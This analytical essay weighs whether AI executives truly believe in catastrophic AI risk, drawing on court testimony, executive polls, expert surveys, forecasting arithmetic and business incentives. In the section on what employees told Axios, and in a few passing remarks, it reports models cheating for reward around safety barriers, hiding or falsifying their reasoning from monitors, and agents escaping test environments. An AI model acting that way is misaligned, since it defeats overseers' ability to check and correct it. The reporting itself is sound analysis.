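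Musk's forecasts sounded pessimistic to the jury and optimistic in The Economist, but they are consistent. If the chance of annihilation is 20 per cent, the chance of avoiding it is 80 per cent, and he can describe either outcome without changing his estimate. The outcome he describes varies with the setting. In court he was asking a jury to punish OpenAI for abandoning its mission, so it helped him if the jurors thought the mission was to save humanity.

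Executives would clear this up by giving a single number in each interview. Someone who predicts the end of money should also be willing to estimate how likely people are to survive to benefit from it.

#### After "Dario is right"

According to Outlook India, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, then added that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public.

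Musk's addition contradicts most of his endorsement. Amodei wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, while Musk expected them to keep improving the models but release less. Withholding models from release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. It could even make things worse if companies used their strongest unreleased models to build the next ones.

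Musk's prediction that research won't slow may be right, but he runs one of the labs, so it is partly a statement about what he intends to do. If he thought Amodei was right, he could have said what xAI would change. IBTimes Australia notes that Anthropic is a large customer for his data-centre capacity, which also gave him a reason to be friendly.

Musk's record gives little sign that he ever stopped believing in the danger. Over 12 years he has described it to journalists, friends and a jury, while going from owning no AI company to funding one, attacking it and founding another. Believing in the danger, even at odds of 20 per cent, didn't stop him from building the technology.

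### What an oath adds

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He said OpenAI had betrayed its promise to remain a non-profit, and the jury rejected his case in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, so testimony may be the best available evidence of what these men believe.

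The threat of perjury is a much weaker check on what executives say they believe about catastrophe than on what they say about events, which emails and other witnesses can contradict. Musk testified under oath that he had "extreme concerns" about AI. If that were false, a prosecutor would have to prove what he was thinking, and no prosecutor is likely to try.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the deposition. Murati now runs a competing company, so she isn't neutral, but inventing the story under oath would have been a real risk.

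Altman's own testimony was less informative. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had reason to say so whether or not it was true. Murati's account is more useful for interpreting his answers about danger. If Altman misled his own chief technology officer about a safety review, listeners should give less weight to his unsupported word on safety, whether he is warning or reassuring.

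The court never tested anyone's estimate of the danger. Musk's lawyers had hired Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude his testimony. She allowed most of it but barred him from discussing a catastrophic or extinction event, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, called it ironic that a company that claims to be about AI safety wanted to keep the risk of extinction from the jury. The judge replied that it was also ironic that his client was "developing the same technology".

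Molo's point is weaker than it sounds, because the trial was about charity law, and a defendant can believe that AI might kill everyone without wanting its accuser to tell the jury so. But this was one of the few places where executives had to answer hostile questions under oath, and the ruling kept anyone from properly examining the question they find hardest. Musk kept raising it anyway, until the judge told him "It's enough" and said the jurors had got the point.

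#### Messages they didn't expect us to read

The emails are more revealing than the testimony because most of the senders weren't writing for the public. In January 2016, while OpenAI's founders were praising openness in interviews, its leading scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He was considering the case in which AI improves very suddenly and someone unscrupulous uses OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe version. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

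The founders were therefore less committed to openness than they sounded, partly because they feared the technology. In this case they discussed the danger among themselves and played it down to outsiders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they made it up for publicity.

Another email shows how hard Altman in particular is to read. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever, who had worked with him for nearly two years, asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals, and said they couldn't fully trust his judgements because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. If his co-founders couldn't tell, outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from interviews.

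Litigants also choose which messages to publicise. OpenAI published a selection to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company and full control of it, while Musk's lawyers chose messages that made Altman look disloyal. At trial, each man said he was defending the original mission. Altman testified that Musk wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The surviving messages show that both men discussed the danger in private, but not how often they did so or what either said by phone.

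### Anonymous polls of chief executives

Anonymous polls let executives give unpopular answers without penalty, but they don't add a penalty for false ones. In the best-known anonymous poll, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at Yale, surveyed 119 chief executives at an invitation-only online summit in June 2023. Forty-two per cent said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. According to Fortune (2023), 8 per cent thought it could happen in five years and 34 per cent in ten, while 58 per cent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

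The 42 per cent, which newspapers found alarming, had agreed only to the weak phrase "has the potential to". A chief executive who thought the chance was one in a thousand could have agreed with it. Someone who expected the danger in 2050 also seems to have had no good answer to choose. Few of the respondents had any special knowledge of AI. Egan, who reported the results for CNN, names the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom among the respondents.

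Although 58 per cent of the chief executives said AI could never destroy humanity, Futurism reports that only 42 per cent in the same survey said people were overstating the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 per cent of the sample, or about 19 chief executives, ruled out AI destroying humanity but did not say the risk of catastrophe was overstated. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that fall short of extinction, or they may have answered quickly between sessions. Either way, the poll is weak evidence of settled beliefs.

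Yale asked different questions in September 2026, at a closed meeting of several dozen executives in Washington. Ninety-three per cent said Trump was wrong to call the threat of catastrophic harm from AI a hoax, and 88 per cent said he should raise cooperation on AI safety with China's president, Xi Jinping. About three quarters expected Trump not to push for shared limits. *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian report on jabarpos.id, cites The Wall Street Journal for these figures.

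The rise from 42 to 93 per cent in three years doesn't measure a rise in worry among chief executives, because the two polls surveyed different people and someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still deny that it's a hoax. The newer poll is more useful as evidence of executives' silence, since many of those present were reluctant to speak publicly for fear of crossing the administration. Chris Layden, who runs the staffing company Kelly, did speak under his own name. Those present came mostly from outside Silicon Valley, from companies such as the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning.

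The same thing happens with subjects other than AI. A year earlier, Yale surveyed 70 executives about White House policies, and Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) reports that they were far more critical in the survey than in public. So an executive's silence about AI risk in 2026 may reflect concern about the president rather than a view about AI.

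Some polls about AI risk measure executives' worries about business, not mass death. In a 2026 survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, 60 per cent of chief executives named AI as a top risk to their industry. According to Inc. Arabia, they were afraid of investing too little and falling behind, or investing too much and wasting the money.

None of these polls can show whether Jensen Huang or Altman says one thing in public and believes another. Anonymity makes people franker, but it also prevents anyone from matching a private answer to a public one. To compare the two, a pollster would have to ask the same executives to answer twice, once by name and once anonymously, and publish how far the two sets of results differ. Even this would barely protect the heads of the frontier companies from being identified, because there are so few of them.

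### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Its sources were more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

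The sources described two technical problems. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, even if that means getting around safety barriers. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher as saying that if companies make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

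These details make the report more valuable than a poll because they include reasons that other researchers can examine, and they come from people who work with models that outsiders can't see. But we can't infer from two dozen sources what share of several thousand employees agree, and people who are worried have more reason to call a reporter than people who aren't. Some of the sources may also have been describing their colleagues' views.

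By November, the July letter on pacing had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). The signatories agreed only that governments should help make a slowdown possible, which a person can support while thinking today's models are fine. Only a few people have publicly backed a stronger claim, and they did so anonymously.

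Neither company told Axios that its employees were wrong. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's statement is a good answer to people who would keep the models internal, and to Musk's suggestion in September.

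The report is harder to use as evidence about executives. Several employees said their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were, but Jacob Coxon had said almost the reverse when he resigned from Anthropic in September. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. In about 2023, an employee of a leading AI company similarly told Obsolete that the founders' concern was "usually" quite genuine.

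Both accounts could be true if executives are more afraid than they sound in interviews but less afraid than the researchers who run the tests. The accounts could also describe different executives. Coxon and the employees who spoke to Axios didn't name the executives they meant, so nobody can compare their accounts with a particular chief executive's public statements.

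## Are forecasts of catastrophe scientific, and does voicing them do harm?

Jensen Huang makes two complaints about people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. He told Ezra Klein that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent has no basis in research. He also called such predictions "hurtful" because, Scribner reports, he thinks young people who expect AI to take their jobs may not go to college. The two complaints need separate answers, because a forecast can be sound and still frighten people.

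### What Hinton means by 10 per cent

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, agrees with much of the first complaint. In August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his are a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. He had used the same phrase in an earlier interview when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He was firm only that the chance was very likely above 1 per cent and below 99.

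He doesn't always use the figure for the same event. In that interview he was talking about AI taking control, with no date, but on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 he was talking about AI killing every human within a decade. He called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume 1 per cent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), the interviewer had supplied the 10 per cent figure, and the interview took place the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

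Both answers can be right only if at least half of all possible takeovers would come within ten years and kill everyone. Hinton may believe that, but more likely he uses 10 per cent to mean that the risk is far too high to ignore. In 2024 he also said that his own impression was above 50 per cent, and that he lowered it to 10 to 20 per cent because other experts were less worried. So his figure partly reflects other experts' guesses, and some of those experts have probably been listening to him.

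Most useful probabilities come from a count or a model. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year because it has records of thousands of fires. Astronomers have few records of large asteroids hitting the Earth, but they can calculate orbits. Nobody has records of a species building machines smarter than itself, or a theory that predicts what such machines would do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't rely on these probability estimates, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They call such estimates "pseudo-quantification". They grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025)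 makes a related criticism of two 2025 publications that treat disaster as almost certain. Those publications are easier to criticize than Hinton, who claims far less.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could justify putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent rather than 7. Asking more people doesn't help much, because their answers are also guesses. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent.

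### Zero is a forecast too

If the probability of catastrophe can't be calculated, there is no basis for saying it is zero. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, made this objection on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He accepted that the forecasts were unreliable but asked whether the same uncertainty applied to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. To justify a probability of exactly zero, Huang would have to know more about future AI than Hinton claims to know.

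A government may not need a precise probability to act on a risk. If an engineer tells a mayor that the dam above the town has between a one in a thousand and a one in a hundred chance of failing this year, the mayor can order an inspection without waiting for a better estimate. In 2023, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher asks how low the bar for taking a risk seriously should be when the harm would be enormous.

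Anyone can check that companies are spending huge sums to make AI more capable, and that their agents have already broken out of test environments. These facts are enough to justify investigating the danger, and they distinguish it from an alien invasion, which might also merit investigation if the standard of evidence were very low. They don't establish whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 20.

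### How little survival proves

People who doubt the forecasts often point out that nothing terrible has happened yet. Suppose the chance of extinction over ten years is 10 per cent, with the same chance *h* each year. Then (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 1.05 per cent, and the chance of surviving the first three years is about 97 per cent.

Someone who puts the risk at zero is certain of surviving those three years. Three uneventful years therefore multiply the odds of the 10 per cent view against the 0 per cent view by only about 0.97. A listener who first thought the two views equally likely would still give the 10 per cent view a probability of about 49 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed the same, halving the odds would take about 66 quiet years. Many people who worry expect the danger to grow as AI improves, which would make the early quiet years even weaker evidence against their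 view.

Huang benefits from the same arithmetic. His "0% chance" covers roughly the four years to 2030, and someone who accepts the 10 per cent view should still put the world's chance of surviving those years at about 96 per cent. If 2030 passes peacefully, Huang will look vindicated whether or not he was right. Survival is strong evidence only against forecasts of near-certain disaster. Three quiet years would cut the odds that a forecast of 99 per cent within ten years is right to about a quarter of what they were.

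### The radiologists

Since survival settles so little, the forecasters' other predictions are worth checking. Hinton's most famous one went badly. In 2016 he told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. The ten years have now passed. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55 per cent since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Gans, who was at the conference, remembers Hinton's extraordinary confidence. Neither of the two other prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

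*Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was harder on himself in a June 2026 interview, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked that cheaper scans would lead hospitals to do more of them, and that he had known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job only interpreting scans. Hinton admits he was "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

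Hinton's second reason is close to Huang's point about tasks and jobs, and Huang can fairly cite the episode. One forecast about employment is limited evidence of how well Hinton predicts, but he made it with great confidence about a technology he had helped to invent, and he badly underestimated how long the change would take. If he is making the same mistake about extinction, "within a decade" is the weakest part of his estimate. The danger would then come later than he fears, which would not justify putting the risk at zero.

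### Forecasts that people can check

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was useful because it had a date, so people could see that it failed. He made another dated forecast in November 2026, when he told The Guardian that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He meant a recoverable accident that would make world leaders pay attention, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* gives two examples: an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power supply and an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week.

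An example with invented numbers shows how much we could learn from such a forecast. Suppose people who share Hinton's worries give this kind of accident a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2027, and people who share Huang's confidence give it 5 per cent. If the accident happens, the odds in favour of the worried view rise tenfold. If it doesn't, they fall by nearly half, about as much as they would after 60 years of mere survival in the earlier calculation.

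Hinton would first have to make his forecast more precise. He gave no probability, and somebody would have to decide how large a blackout counts and how to tell AI's contribution from that of ordinary hackers. Dario Amodei's warning about a botnet would need the same clarifications.

A blackout is also only indirect evidence about extinction, since someone could expect a blackout every year and still think people will always recover. Forecasts about losing control of AI would bear on the dispute more directly. Amodei and Huang could each state the chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI agent keeps running for a week after its developer tries to shut it down. From their answers to a dozen such questions, outsiders could begin to see which of them understands the technology better.

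### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about the beliefs behind their risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with nine statements about AI. He found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may come to resist control.

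Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is a sensible position.

Field also found that many experts didn't know basic ideas in AI safety. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain resources. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

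Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it could easily be that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. The link was also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Opinions barely changed after Field gave each participant a short text, in most cases a warning about technology. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed answered, and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported his work. The clusters are believable, but the percentages may not represent the profession as a whole.

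*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where the two sides differ in public arguments about AI. The researchers used a group of language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each one. For existential risk, the researchers compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of these 9,182 pairs.

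They then looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

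Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether many well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a failure. LeCun has argued about this in public for years, so more reading is unlikely to change his mind.

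The method has limits. For three quarters of the conclusions, the models had to fill in at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check didn't cover the later sorting of disagreements. The speakers may also argue differently in a boardroom than they do on podcasts.

Even so, the findings suggest that Huang is only partly right to call the forecasts unscientific. The numbers aren't scientific, but many of the disagreements behind them are about things researchers can study. For example, they can measure how suddenly new abilities appear as models grow, and test whether one AI system reliably catches another that misbehaves.

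### Do warnings frighten people?

Huang's claim about young people is testable too, and the closest data come from medical students. In a survey of British students, *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, almost half said that AI had made them less likely to consider radiology. An earlier Canadian survey found that AI had discouraged one sixth of the students interested in the field. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports that 26 of 101 students in São Paulo had once considered radiology. Of those 26, 18 had dropped the idea, 11 because of AI. A 2026 review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education*, cites a Swiss survey in which 26 per cent of the students who didn't plan to become radiologists gave AI as one of their reasons.

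A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that he knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and that the country now had its worst shortage of radiologists ever. So Huang has a point, because a confident forecast from a famous scientist may well have left hospitals without some doctors they needed.

But the surveys recorded only what students said about their plans, not what they later did. The questions were also about AI in general, so the students may have been reacting to the technology's progress rather than to anyone's warning. A better test would compare applications to radiology with applications to similar specialties, before and after 2016. More importantly, Hinton's forecast was about jobs, so it tells us little about whether students give up on college because someone says that AI might kill everyone.

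Extinction may frighten people less than nearer harms do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on the public and found more concern about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, executives who want to avoid frightening workers should worry more about what they say about employment than about extinction.

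The warnings haven't scared investors away. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, the same year that the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. Some critics therefore complain instead that talk of doom attracts money by making the technology sound all-powerful. The simplest explanation for the rise is that investors had just seen that people wanted ChatGPT.

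Economists could check whether share prices move after an unexpected warning, but Amodei's September essay would make a poor test. He published it on a Saturday, and President Trump attacked it on the Monday, so any price change could be a response to either man.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, including biased decisions and misinformation. Executives have also used this argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere contrasted doomsday scenarios with "immediate" and "tangible" risks.

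Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in two steps. First, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

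Second, if it has those effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

They found little support for either step. They know of no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Technology executives already had power and money, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually got their way by downplaying dangers. Among politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention is not a fixed quantity either, since concern about one danger of AI can make people more alert to others. They concede some real trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

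Their reply is persuasive against the strong claim that warnings have crowded out everything else. But legislators who passed laws against deepfakes might still have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The California example is also out of date, because the following year the state enacted SB 53, which does deal with catastrophic risk. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether campaigning about extinction does harm.

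*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on public opinion. It reports three online experiments, with hypotheses registered beforehand, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

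Headlines about existential threats made participants believe more strongly that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. The drop in the second experiment was probably a fluke, though the third included no British participants.

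These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about legislators and charities, the groups critics mainly have in mind, because those groups have to divide limited hearing time and budgets between harms. A closer test would show some participants a warning, then ask all of them to divide a fixed sum between present and future harms. Researchers could also compare the hearing hours and grant money devoted to each kind of harm before and after the May 2023 statement on extinction.

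## Do business and political interests explain the answers?

Critics accuse executives who warn about AI of trying to make their products sound powerful, attract investors or win rules that keep competitors out (regulatory capture). Other critics say executives who reassure the public are protecting their sales.

Executives make such accusations too. Jensen Huang told CBS that people who spread fear of a technology they are building "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though Hong also quotes him saying he didn't know their motives. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic has long argued for regulation even when this got it accused of hype or capture. His reply to critics in August was disarming but didn't answer the accusation. He said they should complain that AI companies haven't yet kept their big promises, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing", according to Fortune's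 *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

A column in The Indian Express, *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*, accuses Huang of financing his customers' purchases of his chips, then flying to Washington to explain why more people should be able to buy them, even if the chips could do harm.

### What the charges predict

Anyone can find a selfish motive for a statement after hearing it. A fairer test of each accusation is to ask what executives would say if it were true.

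If executives warn to create hype, we would expect them to warn most when they are raising money and to ask for nothing that would delay their next product. If they warn to achieve regulatory capture, the leading companies should warn, the companies behind them should object, and the rules the leaders propose should hurt their rivals more than themselves. If executives reassure people to protect sales, those with the most to lose from a slowdown should be the most reassuring, and they should become more reassuring as a slowdown becomes more likely.

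Hype and regulatory capture are conflicting goals, though critics often accuse Amodei of wanting both. An investor who is paying for fast growth doesn't want to hear that the company would prefer slower growth.

In December 2024 Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, compiled what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction from AI. He reasoned that if the fear served their interests, they should be among the people promoting it most. Most dismissed it or said nothing. Elon Musk was the only person then running one of these companies who had explicitly said that AI threatens humanity's existence. Lovely found no statement from C.C. Wei, who runs the chip manufacturer TSMC.

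The table updates the comparison to late 2026 and adds the frontier companies. It gives the year of an executive's clearest answer if that answer is older.

| Company and speaker | Main source of revenue | Likely effect of a slowdown on it | Stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Access to its models | New models come later, but it keeps its lead if rivals slow down too | Warns; wants pacing and binding rules |
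| OpenAI (Altman) | Access to its models | Much the same | Warns; supports pacing |
| SpaceX, including xAI (Musk) | Rockets and satellite internet | Small | Warns; expects research to continue |
| Google (Pichai, Hassabis) | Advertising | Small, with a chance to catch up | Pichai is optimistic; Hassabis supports pacing |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Advertising | Small, with a chance to catch up | Rejects a joint slowdown |
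| Microsoft (Nadella) | Software and cloud services | Less demand for training | Wants human control; open to pacing |
| Amazon (Jassy) | Online shopping and cloud services | Less demand for training | Praises the benefits; silent on extinction (2024) |
| Apple (Cook) | iPhones | Very small | Called for regulation; didn't answer on extinction (2023) |
| Nvidia (Huang) | AI chips | Probably the largest loss | "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 |

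Huang's position fits the charge that sales interests shape executives' answers. Amodei's and Altman's positions fit the charge of regulatory capture, since their companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together. The positions in the other rows are harder to explain this way.

Mark Zuckerberg's business interests should lead him to welcome a slowdown. After Amodei's essay, the Taiwanese news site udn listed Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the likely winners from a pause by the leading developers, because their own models trailed. He may fear limits that would keep companies in their current ranking, but then his interest depends on the details of a rule nobody has written. Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis both work for Alphabet, yet they sound quite different. Tim Cook could have warned about extinction with almost no harm to Apple's business, but he did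 not.

Neither charge fits Peng Zhang of Z.ai, who signed a call to ban superintelligence. His company publishes open models in China, so it would not benefit from American rules that protected Anthropic. Musk and Altman were both warning publicly about the risk by early 2015, before OpenAI existed.

A reader of Lovely's essay suggested that executives' answers follow their market strategies, and quoted a paper about two organisations with close ties to Microsoft. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, defended open-source AI, while OpenAI argued against opening the most powerful models. According to the paper, each had a commercial reason for its position. Both reasons may be real, but we learn little about either position from an explanation that fits opposite positions equally well.

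Lovely's finding is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence against the charge that a few frontier companies gain from fear, because their interests differ from those of Apple or Amazon. Since he wrote, SpaceX and Anthropic, whose leaders warn about AI risk, have also become two of the world's most valuable technology companies. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic reached about $2 trillion in November. They don't fit the pattern that seemed to hold in 2024, when founders appeared to stop warning as they grew rich.

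### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's share offering

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and he must have known that investors would read it. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its share prospectus in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*. It filed publicly on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November after the company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock in the largest initial public offering ever.

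Alberto Romero mentions the theory that the essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", but thinks Amodei is mostly honest, partly because he was calling for safety rules long before he had the power to impose any. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed his comments for the IPO, though a company that had timed them would be unlikely to leave any.

A better test is whether the essay was likely to raise the price. People who pay more than a trillion dollars for a company are paying mostly for products it hasn't made yet, and Amodei told them those products should come more slowly. The following Monday, AMD's shares fell 4 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent and those of SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). President Trump attacked the essay the same day, but he also promised no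 slowdown, which should have pushed these shares up.

Anthropic wasn't yet listed, so it had no share price that could show how the essay affected its value. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company later sold its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. Including staff options and similar rights to shares, that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion discussed in early October. Between then and the sale, a market crash had wiped out about $3 trillion. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute the fall in AI shares to doubts that AI revenue would ever match the spending on data centres. The offering price is therefore consistent with either account of the essay.

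Some versions of the hype charge don't depend on investors liking a slowdown. A model that frightens its own makers sounds powerful, which may make customers want it. Fear could help sell a model that is good at finding software flaws. It is less useful for selling when the warnings concern the failures Amodei wrote about, which included incidents at Anthropic, because a company that wants to sell agents to banks gains little by telling them that agents sometimes attack strangers.

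The longer record doesn't fit the hype charge well either. In October 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller and badly needed money, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how wonderful the world could be if AI goes well. Lovely read it partly as an attempt to shed his reputation as a doomer. If fear attracts investors, Amodei had a reason to emphasize the dangers then instead.

The offering did create pressure for the future. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It must grow a great deal to pay for them, and the commitments could be a sign that Amodei doesn't expect to slow down much. Ordinary shareholders can't dictate his decisions, since the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the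 day of the listing he promised to take as long as necessary over safety, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make that promise easier to keep, but they also prevent anyone else from enforcing it.

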